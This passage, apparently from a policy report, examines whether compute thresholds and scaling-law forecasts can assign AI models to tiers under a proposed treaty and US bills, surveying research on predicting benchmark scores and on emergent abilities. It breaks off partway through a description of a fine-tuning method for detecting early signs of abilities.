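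A company could comply exactly with a limit on inputs, for instance by using no more than twice the compute of its last run, but such a limit controls capability only loosely. At the rates of improvement that Bengio and colleagues cite, doubling the compute a year later would have the same effect as using 4 to 12 times the last run's compute without those improvements.

The sponsors describe the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The choice between the two bounds may be part of that flexibility. However, Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and they consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

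### A company's judgment about its next model

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay pretraining was a judgment about a model that did not yet exist. A compute threshold probably would not have prompted it, because leading models passed 10^25 FLOP years ago and Anthropic would have learned nothing new about its next model from crossing that line again. The decision is not evidence that anyone can forecast a tier accurately. A company can sensibly improve its security while very unsure what it is about to build, and the precaution may still have been reasonable if the model turns out weaker than feared. A treaty body would need to know which abilities the company expected, on what evidence, and what level of security it thought they required. It would also need the power to hold a competitor with the same forecast to the same standard, because one company's voluntary decision does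 not bind others.

### Is compute the right trigger?

The main argument for using compute is still that the developer knows it in advance and inspectors can check it, since frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips that are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues add that numerical limits avoid disputes over the meaning of qualitative terms, and they cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent. Inspectors who can count chips would also have an easier job than the seismologists who monitored that limit. A compute threshold also exempts most people from filing, such as a student who trains a small model for a class using far less than 10^22 FLOP.

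A fixed threshold goes out of date as methods improve. The FRONTIER Act's July text requires officials to review the threshold at least every two years and to take more efficient algorithms into account, but it lets them only raise the number, even though more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it.

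The FRONTIER text counts the compute for the original training plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Suppose a company plans 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and expects to need another 10^25 for reinforcement learning, which keeps it under the 10^26 threshold. If reinforcement learning, the stage whose compute is hardest to predict, takes three times as much as planned, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and exceeds the threshold. A declaration of compute can therefore also be wrong, though the company would see the overrun coming and could report it or stop.

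The more serious objection for a treaty with tiers is that compute only roughly indicates a model's tier, as GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 show. Compute is much better suited to deciding which developers must file a declaration than to deciding what duties they should have. A fair amount of error is acceptable with a low filing threshold, since false alarms only create some paperwork. Errors would be far more serious if the same number also decided who had to host inspectors for six months.

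An older American proposal, a model bill drafted by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, combined the two approaches. The blogger thezvi quotes from it in *RTFB*. The bill classed a system trained with at least 10^24 FLOP as "medium-concern" by default, a threshold thezvi thought too low. The next tier up, "high-concern", depended on capability. It covered systems with at least one ability that could pose major security risks, and systems "at or very near the frontier of AI development".

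A developer could place a planned model in the medium tier from its compute alone. The leading companies could often place theirs in the high tier as well, since they presumably know that they are near the frontier. Classification would be harder for companies somewhat behind the leaders, whose models might or might not have a dangerous ability. In those cases, the model's tier would depend on a forecast of what it could do.

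## How accurately do scaling laws predict test scores?

Researchers can often predict a language model's score on a familiar test to within two to four percentage points before they train it, by extending the trend from smaller models. The compute ratio measures how far they must extend the trend. It is the planned run's compute divided by that of the largest model used to make the forecast. In most published successes, the ratio is 200 or less and the researchers used the same recipe (the data and training methods) for every model.

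### Predicting the loss

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper behind a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the finished model's loss on text it has not seen, and N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from small models. E is the loss that even an infinitely large model with unlimited data would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly (a sentence that begins "My sister lives in" can continue in thousands of ways). A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited data. The exponents a and b determine how fast these extra losses shrink as N and D grow. If a is 0.35, doubling the model's size cuts A/N^a by a little over a fifth.

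To estimate the constants, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and record the losses. A computer then searches for the five values that bring the formula closest to those losses. The Chinchilla estimates are based on more than 400 models, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) repeats the fit for C4, a public collection of web text, assuming that the two exponents are equal, and gets E ≈ 1.87, A ≈ 521, B ≈ 1,488 and a = b ≈ 0.353.

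Suppose a developer has trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. It now plans one of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the C4 constants, the calculation looks like this:

| | Small model | Planned model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (6 × N × D) | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| E | 1.869 | 1.869 |
| Size penalty, A/N^a | 0.349 | 0.078 |
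| Data penalty, B/D^b | 0.347 | 0.077 |
| Predicted loss | 2.56 | 2.02 |

With 4,900 times as much compute, the loss falls by about a fifth. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 7.7 to 13.2 percent, and unlimited training would raise it only to 15.4 percent.

Most of the predicted loss is E, which no amount of training can remove. Under this formula, halving the compute while keeping the same ratio of parameters to training data would therefore raise the loss by only 1 percent. This means that a 1 percent error in the predicted loss is as large as the error from misstating the compute by a factor of two.

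The formula also shows why a declaration of compute should give N and D separately, since the same total FLOP can produce different losses. The planned model in the example has 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the split that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Many developers use far more tokens, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Apertus, for example, has 214 per parameter. With the C4 constants, a model of its size and data would have a loss of 1.98, while the same compute spent on a 231-billion-parameter model with fewer tokens would give 1.97. Closing that gap at Apertus's ratio of tokens to parameters would take about 1.6 times the compute.

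The constants depend on the data and the fitting method. For a budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the Chinchilla paper estimates the best model size at 40 billion parameters using one method on one collection of web text, and at 73 billion using another method on C4. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), which proposes a rival formula, also finds that Chinchilla's predictions get worse as the gap in compute grows between the models used for fitting and those used for testing.

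### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 are still the boldest published. OpenAI used a simpler formula, L = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, b is negative and c, like E, is the irreducible loss. It fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the formula predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code "with high accuracy".

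OpenAI also forecast an ability, which is closer to what a treaty would need. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in Python, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = α / C^k

where α and k are positive constants. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The other groups went almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

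The missing 15 problems are the ones a treaty body would care about most, because the threshold for a high tier would presumably consist of tasks that earlier models could not do. Small models solve these problems so rarely that nobody can estimate the pass rate, so there is no trend to extend.

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 came slightly too late to count as advance declarations. OpenAI predicted the loss shortly after the run started and registered its HumanEval predictions before the run ended, although it used no results from the run. It also reported that extending the trend would have failed on a test called Hindsight Neglect, where larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the pattern. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before future large runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

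### Two steps from compute to a score

OpenAI published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, so outsiders could not repeat the exercise. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a full method. It uses a "ladder", a set of small models of increasing size, to make a forecast in two steps.

The first step uses the Chinchilla formula, but applies it to task loss, which is the model's loss on the correct answers to a particular test. For example, one HellaSwag question describes a woman outdoors with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and offers four continuations. The task loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct continuation.

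The second step converts the task loss, T, into a score with an S-shaped curve:

score = g + h / (1 + e^(k(T − T₀)))

Here g is the score from random guessing, h is the difference between g and the curve's maximum, T₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k is the steepness. A weak model has a high loss and scores no better than guessing. As the loss falls past T₀, the score rises quickly, then levels off.

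Errors in the loss forecast from the first step affect the predicted score most where the curve is steep. On a test with four choices per question, g is 25 and h is 75. If k is 10, an error of 0.02 in the forecast loss changes the predicted score by almost 4 points near the middle of the curve, but by only about 1 point when the model scores around 30 percent.

Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths for each size. Together these models used less than 1 percent of the compute for the two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The target models used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest small model. All the models had the same architecture and data mix.

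The forecasts covered eight multiple-choice tests. On four of them, including HellaSwag and MMLU (questions from 57 academic and professional subjects), the error was under 2 points for both targets. Across all eight, the error averaged 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions and one of the two worst cases, the forecasts were too low by about 17 percent of the actual score. Errors in this direction lead a developer to declare too low a tier.

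When Bhagia and colleagues used the same ladder for a 32-billion-parameter model, at a ratio of nearly 600, the errors grew, and they were still larger on the noisier tests. The researchers had measured noise by how much results varied over the last ten checkpoints of the largest of their small models. Tests with more variation in the loss tended to have larger forecasting errors, with a correlation of 0.82. A developer could run this check before filing a declaration and tell the treaty body which of its forecasts to trust least.

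The scoring method made the task easier. The researchers checked which answer the model gave the highest probability instead of having it choose a letter from A to D, because models with fewer than several billion parameters cannot do that reliably. Even with this easier scoring, a forecaster must predict more than the right answer's probability, since the score also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong choices. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) identified this dependence as a main reason multiple-choice results are hard to predict.

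### Going straight to the score

A forecaster can also skip the loss and relate compute directly to the score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, used almost the same formula as OpenAI:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the score corrected for lucky guesses, so 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect score. A and α are constants for each test. The study covers 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. The researchers fitted the constants on runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger.

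On 12 tests, the average error was about 2 points. The smallest error was half a point, on science questions, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Two versions of the two-step method, applied to the same models, missed by an average of 4.4 and 4.7 points. The two-step curves sometimes fitted the small models more closely than a direct curve did but still predicted the large ones less accurately. An inspector should therefore judge a forecast by how well the method predicted models that the developer had left out when fitting the curve, and give little weight to how closely the curve fits the old results.

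Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with an average error above 30 points when they predicted scores in a single step. The two results may be compatible, because the conditions were different. Krajewski and colleagues kept 20 tokens per parameter in their main tests, excluded runs that scored within 5 points of chance, and extended the trend by a factor of 6.7. Bhagia and colleagues varied the tokens per parameter, used much smaller models, and extended the trend by a factor of up to 200. The direct method has beaten the two-step method at short range, but nobody has shown that it would do so at long range.

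Distance matters especially for hard tests. Suppose the largest small model scores 5 percent, and the developer can't tell from its data whether α is 0.20 or 0.25. For the next model up, at a compute ratio of 6.7, the two values predict 13 and 16 percent, a difference that hardly matters. At a ratio of 200, they predict 35 and 45 percent, a difference that could easily decide the model's tier.

### Sorting questions by difficulty

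One curve has to describe a whole test in both methods, although the questions in it may behave quite differently. Some are easy for every model, some get steadily easier with compute, and some stay out of reach until models are large. Researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, sorted the questions before fitting anything. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, describe the procedure:

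1. Have each small model answer every question 100 times, and record how often it is right.
2. Group the questions on which the pass rates rise in a similar way from model to model.
3. Fit a separate curve to each group, and discard groups that show no steady improvement.
4. Predict the large model's score on the remaining questions, and convert that into a score for the whole test.

One study used eight models with up to 12 billion parameters to predict the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model trained with about 27 times as much compute. It covered eight tests, including competition mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. The average error was 1.55 points and the largest was 2.68. Four older methods had average errors between 3.1 and 5.3 points on the same model, and one of them was off by 13 points on a reasoning test.

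These are the best results from any of the recent studies, but for the last step the researchers used the scores of Qwen2-72B, an existing open model about as capable as the one they were forecasting. Without those scores, the average error rose to 2.65 points and the largest to almost 5. A company about to train the most capable model in the world has no comparable model to use.

The procedure also excludes any question that no small model solved in 100 attempts, because Xu and colleagues can't estimate when a larger model will start to solve it. They assume that a model's score on the predictable questions indicates how it will do on the others. This worked for ordinary tests, where the two kinds of question cover similar material, but it might not work for a dangerous ability that no existing model has.

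Xu and colleagues tried two changes to the recipe, and both increased the error. They first applied the question groups to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The average error doubled to 3.1 points, and the programming forecast was off by 8 points. They also used small models that had gone through a final stage of training on high-quality data to predict scores after that stage. The average error was 2.2 points, and the error on a test of general knowledge was 4.8 points.

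That final stage added only an eighth more tokens, but it raised the 70-billion-parameter model's average score by about 4 points. A developer who predicted the scores after the main stage perfectly but left out the final stage would have been off by more than the forecasting method was.

### Tests where the model writes its own answer

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests with short answers that a computer can check against a list. What a model can produce, such as a working attack on a piece of software, would matter more for a treaty. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) studied a simple case of this, models writing out solutions to math problems. It used 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a harder set from competitions.

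The researchers used models from Pythia, a public family with up to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same collection of text. The target was the largest Pythia model at the end of its training, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The researchers first made a forecast as if they had only the models trained with the least compute, then repeated it with models trained with more and more compute. This method, called backtesting, shows how close to the target's compute a forecaster's models need to be.

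For a single attempt at each GSM8K problem, forecasts from compute became useful only when the largest available model was within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors were larger and the fitted constants were unreliable. For 10,000 attempts at each problem, the largest model had to be within a factor of about 30. An attacker who can check automatically whether an attempt worked may well let a model try thousands of times, so the factor of 30 could be the relevant limit.

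Even within the limit, the forecasts were fairly rough. For a single attempt, the error settled at around 10 percent of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate is 5 percent, an error of that size could put the forecast anywhere from 3.7 to 6.7 percent.

The researchers also tried predicting pass rates from the probability that a model assigns to a correct reference solution. On GSM8K this relationship was very steady, and its constants hardly changed when they used models with 100,000 times less compute than the target. But it predicted the target's pass rate only about as accurately as compute did, and it was less steady on MATH. It is also hard to use before training, because the probability that the target model will assign to the solution must itself be forecast.

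### Letting a neural network make the forecast

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network called NeuNeu to do the forecasting, whereas the methods above all start from a formula that somebody chose. NeuNeu learned from records of 144 training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. It uses a model's test scores from the first 20 percent of a run, and the probabilities the model gives to individual pieces of text, to predict how the scores will develop.

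On 66 classification tasks, the average error was 1.99 points. A standard S-curve that converts loss into a score was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true loss at every later point in the run. All of that error came from this conversion, the second of the two steps, so a developer using the curve would have mispredicted the scores even with a perfect prediction of loss.

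NeuNeu also gives a range with each prediction. The ranges meant to contain 80 percent of results contained 77.6 percent, so they were slightly too narrow. If the misses split evenly above and below, about one result in nine would be higher than the top of NeuNeu's range. None of the other recent studies tested ranges in this way. A treaty body would need ranges because a forecast of 50 percent, give or take 2 points, calls for different precautions from one of 50 percent, give or take 20.

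Hu and colleagues also ran the most thorough test of what happens when the recipe changes, trying NeuNeu on data it had not seen, on the Pythia models, and on a model with a different kind of architecture. Its error remained lower than that of every method it was compared with. The standard formulas had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones.

NeuNeu cannot make a forecast until the training run has started. Predicting the end of a run from its first fifth means extending the trend by a factor of only five, but in a 100-day run the first forecast would arrive on day 20. A developer could therefore use NeuNeu to correct a declaration, but not to make the original one. The researchers also tested it only on classification, and they note that tasks where a model writes its own answer may behave differently.

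### A bigger run with a new recipe

The table sets out the conditions under which each forecast succeeded.

| Forecast | Compute ratio | Tests | Data and methods | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | At least 1,000 | Part of HumanEval | Same methods, few details published | No figure published |
| Bhagia and colleagues | 80 and 200 | 8 multiple-choice tests | Same | About 4 points |
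| Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7 | 12, including math and code | Same | About 2 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 27 | 8, including math and code | Same | 1.55 points, or 2.65 without an outside model |
| Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues | Useful up to about 100 | 256 math problems | Same | About 10 percent of −log pass rate |
| Hu and colleagues | Up to 5, within a run | 66 classification tasks | Some unfamiliar | About 2 points |

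A developer planning its largest run usually has an earlier model that is close enough in compute. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the new run will use about five times as much compute as last year's flagship. But the developer will have changed its data and methods since then, and may have changed the architecture. It can also train small models with the new recipe, but these will be much further from the target in compute. The researchers in most of these studies, by contrast, had models that used the target's recipe and were close to it in compute.

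The training recipe affects test scores enough to matter for forecasts. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models on the same sources of text in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series got different scores on HellaSwag and on a set of reasoning problems. Krajewski and colleagues found a larger effect when they replaced their mixture of web text, code and mathematics with C4 alone. Scores on general questions still rose predictably with compute, but the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics, so a forecast of programming ability from compute alone would have been wrong.

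Changes that seem purely technical can also affect scores. ByteDance's researchers compared two schedules for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the model. At the same loss, one schedule consistently gave lower scores on math problems. A change like that would make the second step of a two-step forecast, from loss to score, inaccurate even if the first step were perfect. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) analyze public results for hundreds of models and conclude that no single curve can describe how performance grows across different model families.

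A developer could address this by training a medium-sized model with the new recipe, using 1 percent of the planned compute to keep the compute ratio at 100. For a run five times the size of Grok 4's, that comes to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times what Apertus used and more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A leading company could afford this, and a treaty could reasonably require it. But the test model would be powerful enough to need its own declaration, which would have to be based on an even smaller model.

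No published study has checked whether the method works at that scale. Apart from GPT-4, the largest target in the table is ByteDance's 70-billion-parameter model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took more than 100 times as much compute. The companies that train frontier models may have better evidence, since such forecasts are useful to them but they have little reason to publish them. A treaty body could ask a developer to backtest its forecasting method by applying it to the data the developer had before training its previous flagship model and comparing the prediction with that model's actual scores.

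The tests also differ. Most of those in the table measure how well a pretrained model answers short questions, some of which small models already get right. Tier 3 in the example depends on much longer tasks, such as attacking a well-defended network. It is harder to predict how agents will do on these tasks, or to predict abilities that small models do not show at all.

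## Do some abilities appear without warning?

Small language models do gain some abilities abruptly, and nobody can rule out that a large model will gain a dangerous one the same way. However, many of the best-known jumps in test scores came from scoring methods that hid steady progress.

When a score stays at zero, or at the level of guessing, in every small model and then rises in a larger one, there are at least three possible explanations:

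- The ability jumped. Smaller models could not do the task even in part, and the larger one can.
- The score jumped. The models were getting steadily better, but the test gave credit only for complete success.
- Nobody had measured the precursor. Something in the smaller models pointed to the coming ability, but no one had tested for it.

An ability that appears abruptly may still have a precursor. The worst case for a developer declaring a tier is an ability that appears abruptly and has no precursor anyone knows how to measure.

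### The jumps that began the dispute

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. An ability that meets this definition could not have been predicted just by extending the smaller models' scores. The paper lists dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until their training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

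Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause, and proposed trying a different design at a similar size. Google later trained PaLM without that change, and its largest version beat chance at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so more compute was enough. A developer that trusted the original explanation would have left this ability out of its forecast for PaLM.

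Wei and colleagues thought that the compute needed for an ability could vary between models. A mid-sized PaLM model did better than chance on 14 tests that the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models had failed, although it had fewer parameters and used less training compute. Better data may have been the reason. A treaty therefore could not simply list the training FLOP at which each dangerous ability appears.

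Some techniques for getting better answers also worked only in large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step helped with math problems only in models trained with more than roughly 10^23 FLOP. A developer that tried this on small models would have seen no benefit, and might not have used it when testing the large one.

### Tests that give no partial credit

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the way researchers scored the tests had produced many of these jumps. Suppose a task takes L steps and a model gets each step right with probability p. If the steps are independent, then

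chance of completing the whole task = p^L

In their examples a step is a single token, such as one digit of a sum, but the arithmetic is the same for longer steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Practically never |
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A researcher who recorded only whether the model completed the 50-step task would see almost no successes until accuracy per step passed 90 percent, and the ability would then seem to appear suddenly.

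A test with too few problems can miss early signs of an ability. A model that is right half the time at each step solves a ten-step problem about once in a thousand attempts. On a test with 100 such problems, it would score zero about nine times out of ten. A tester would need about 3,000 problems to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked the argument on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a fully correct answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but generated more test problems, even the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92 percent of the reported jumps appeared under two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer and one that gives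 credit only for ranking the right option first. They also used strict scoring rules to produce jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tests, small models assigned more probability to the correct answers as model size increased, even while their scores stayed flat. But nobody could tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise.

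Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that the steps are not really independent. They also say that their results show some claimed emergent abilities were artifacts, but do not rule out such abilities in language models. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

### When only complete success matters

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under pass-or-fail scoring but rises smoothly under a finer measure. For a treaty, whether an ability is called emergent matters less than the harm it can do. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to shut down a hospital's network has not shut it down. If Tier 3 covers models that carry out such attacks by themselves, its threshold has to depend on completing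 the whole attack. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that the measures policymakers care about may be all-or-nothing by nature.

Suppose Tier 3 begins at 50 percent success on ten-step attacks. A model with 90 percent accuracy per step completes 35 percent of attacks and stays in Tier 2. Its successor, with 95 percent accuracy per step, completes 60 percent and belongs in Tier 3. Suppose the developer's forecast of 95 percent could be off by 2 points either way. That would be a good forecast even for a familiar test, but the success rate on whole attacks could then be from 48 to 74 percent, and the model could fall in either tier.

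Measuring single steps is still worthwhile because it gives the developer a trend to extend long before any model completes the task. But converting accuracy per step into success on the whole task is difficult, since p^L can be badly wrong. If a model is perfect at every step of half the attacks and 80 percent accurate on the rest, its average accuracy is 90 percent. The formula then gives a success rate of 35 percent, but the true rate is 55 percent. The formula can also fail if an agent notices when a step has failed and can try it once more. If the second attempt is as good as the first, accuracy per step rises from 90 to 99 percent and success on the whole task from 35 to 90 percent. In both cases the simple calculation leads the developer to declare too low a tier. A treaty body should want the conversion checked on tasks that existing models sometimes complete.

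### How wrong answers spoil a forecast

The 2023 paper recommended smoother scoring, but this turned out not to be enough for multiple-choice tests. In the later study, which appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues examined why downstream capabilities are hard to predict. They traced where predictability is lost by following each question from the model's raw probabilities to its final score, across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

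On ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions, the raw probability of the correct answer rose reliably with compute for about 90 percent of the questions (a correlation above 0.75). Scoring next compares the correct answer with the other options, and after that step only about 40 percent of the questions showed such a strong correlation. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

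Multiple-choice accuracy is harder to predict because it also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong answers. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and splits the rest evenly among three others, it gets the question right. If it still gives the correct option 0.4 but puts 0.5 on one wrong option, it gets the question wrong. A larger model can even miss a question that a smaller one got right, despite giving the correct option a higher probability, because the probability of a wrong option rose more.

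These changes don't cancel out over thousands of questions, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another affects the score only if one of them was close to beating the right answer. For the same reason, a smoother score that still depends on the wrong options, such as the one that made LaMDA's jumps disappear, does not restore the lost predictability.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong answer to every question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, which is encouraging. But the spread covers several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether such trends would extend reliably to larger models. Until this is known, a treaty that uses multiple-choice tests should ask developers to keep the probabilities their small models gave to every option, since the final scores omit most of that information.

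### How many tests follow a clean trend?

The successful forecasts in the previous section mostly covered tests already known to be predictable, or left out questions that were not. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined all 46 tests from an earlier scaling study and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, went up and down, were too noisy to use, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

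Small changes in method altered the trends too. Researchers compare models trained on different data by measuring each model's loss on the same text. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the choice of that text could reverse the result. When they measured loss on a collection called C4, models trained on another collection, RedPajama, seemed to improve sooner on a test of conversational questions than models trained on C4. The models trained on C4 looked better when loss was measured on computer code.

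They then compared ten tests that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, one group's scores rose and fell irregularly, while the other's followed a smooth curve. The groups had used different models, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend, apparently because its models were too similar in loss to reveal one.

A careful developer could probably predict scores on more than 39 percent of tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a test as predictable only if its scores fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation, so tests that followed an S-shaped curve counted as unpredictable. Forecasters can fit an S-curve if some of their models have reached the steep part. The study also drew on data from only two projects. Still, a developer can't tell whether a new test is predictable until it has run the test on models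 of several sizes, and a treaty's tests for dangerous abilities would often be new.

Some irregular results may come from badly tuned small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, varying settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not get a usable scaling law for the loss. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models are less sensitive to their settings, so a developer that tunes only its flagship carefully will compare good large models with bad small ones. An inspector could reasonably ask how many settings the developer tried. Better tuning and scoring will not remove every surprise. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes from the literature that well-chosen measures reduce irregular scaling without eliminating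 it, and warns that small errors in the loss compound when a forecaster extends a curve.

### Abilities that really do jump

A score may stay flat and then suddenly rise because the model's loss must first fall below a threshold. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same data and tested them on 12 tasks. On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, models of every size scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores rose.

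Du and colleagues also checked whether strict scoring caused the flat stretch. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, they measured the probability the models gave to the correct choice instead of marking answers right or wrong, and the flat stretch remained. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) similarly found that small models of different sizes, trained on artificial sequences, learned to resume a sequence they had seen earlier when they reached about the same loss, though the smallest model deviated slightly.

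This partly helps a developer, because loss is what it can forecast best. If the threshold for an ability is known from earlier models, the developer can estimate whether the planned model will cross it. Scores also rose gradually after the threshold, which leaves some time to react. But the figure of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' data and method of splitting text into tokens, so another developer would have to find its own. And for an ability that no model has yet shown, the threshold is unknown. Du and colleagues' smaller models, trained on up to 500 billion tokens, never did better than guessing on the four hard tasks, and nobody could have told from their scores where the rise would begin.

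The most direct evidence of real jumps comes from tracking single abilities during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed in their random starting values. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by giving 9 after the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8.

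The probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of the run, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints, usually less than 1 percent of the training run apart. The timing of this rise varied at random. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

Strict scoring can't explain this jump, because the researchers tracked a probability. Some slow progress may still have escaped notice, since a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand looks flat on an ordinary graph. The researchers also found a cause inside the models. A language model has components called attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. The jump came when several heads settled into the pattern the task needed. When the researchers copied the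 patterns of 16 heads from a later checkpoint into the one just before the jump, the earlier checkpoint could do most of what the later one could.

A forecast for such an ability can only be a probability, because a developer trains its largest model once and sees only one of the possible outcomes. The uncertainty seems to matter most for abilities that are barely within a model's reach, since bigger models learned the same tasks in every run. Those borderline abilities may also decide a model's tier. But the models in these runs are thousands of times smaller than frontier models, and the tasks are very simple. Nobody has shown that a complex skill such as attacking a network appears in one step. If it depends on many small skills that models learn at different moments, it could improve quite smoothly even though each small skill appears suddenly.

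Some jumps in ability result from a model's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, the stages through which it processes text. Scoring the task differently does not remove this limit. Developers know how many layers a model will have before training it, so they could predict this kind of jump exactly, but only for tasks simple enough to analyze mathematically.

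### Finding early signs

Researchers have begun to look for precursors that a forecaster could measure in models that still fail the task. Snell and colleagues do it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. Fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more examples move it further. Their method has four steps:

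1. Take checkpoints of a small model that does no better than guessing.
2. Fine-tune each one on the task with different numbers of examples.
3. For each number of examples, find the loss at which scores begin to rise.
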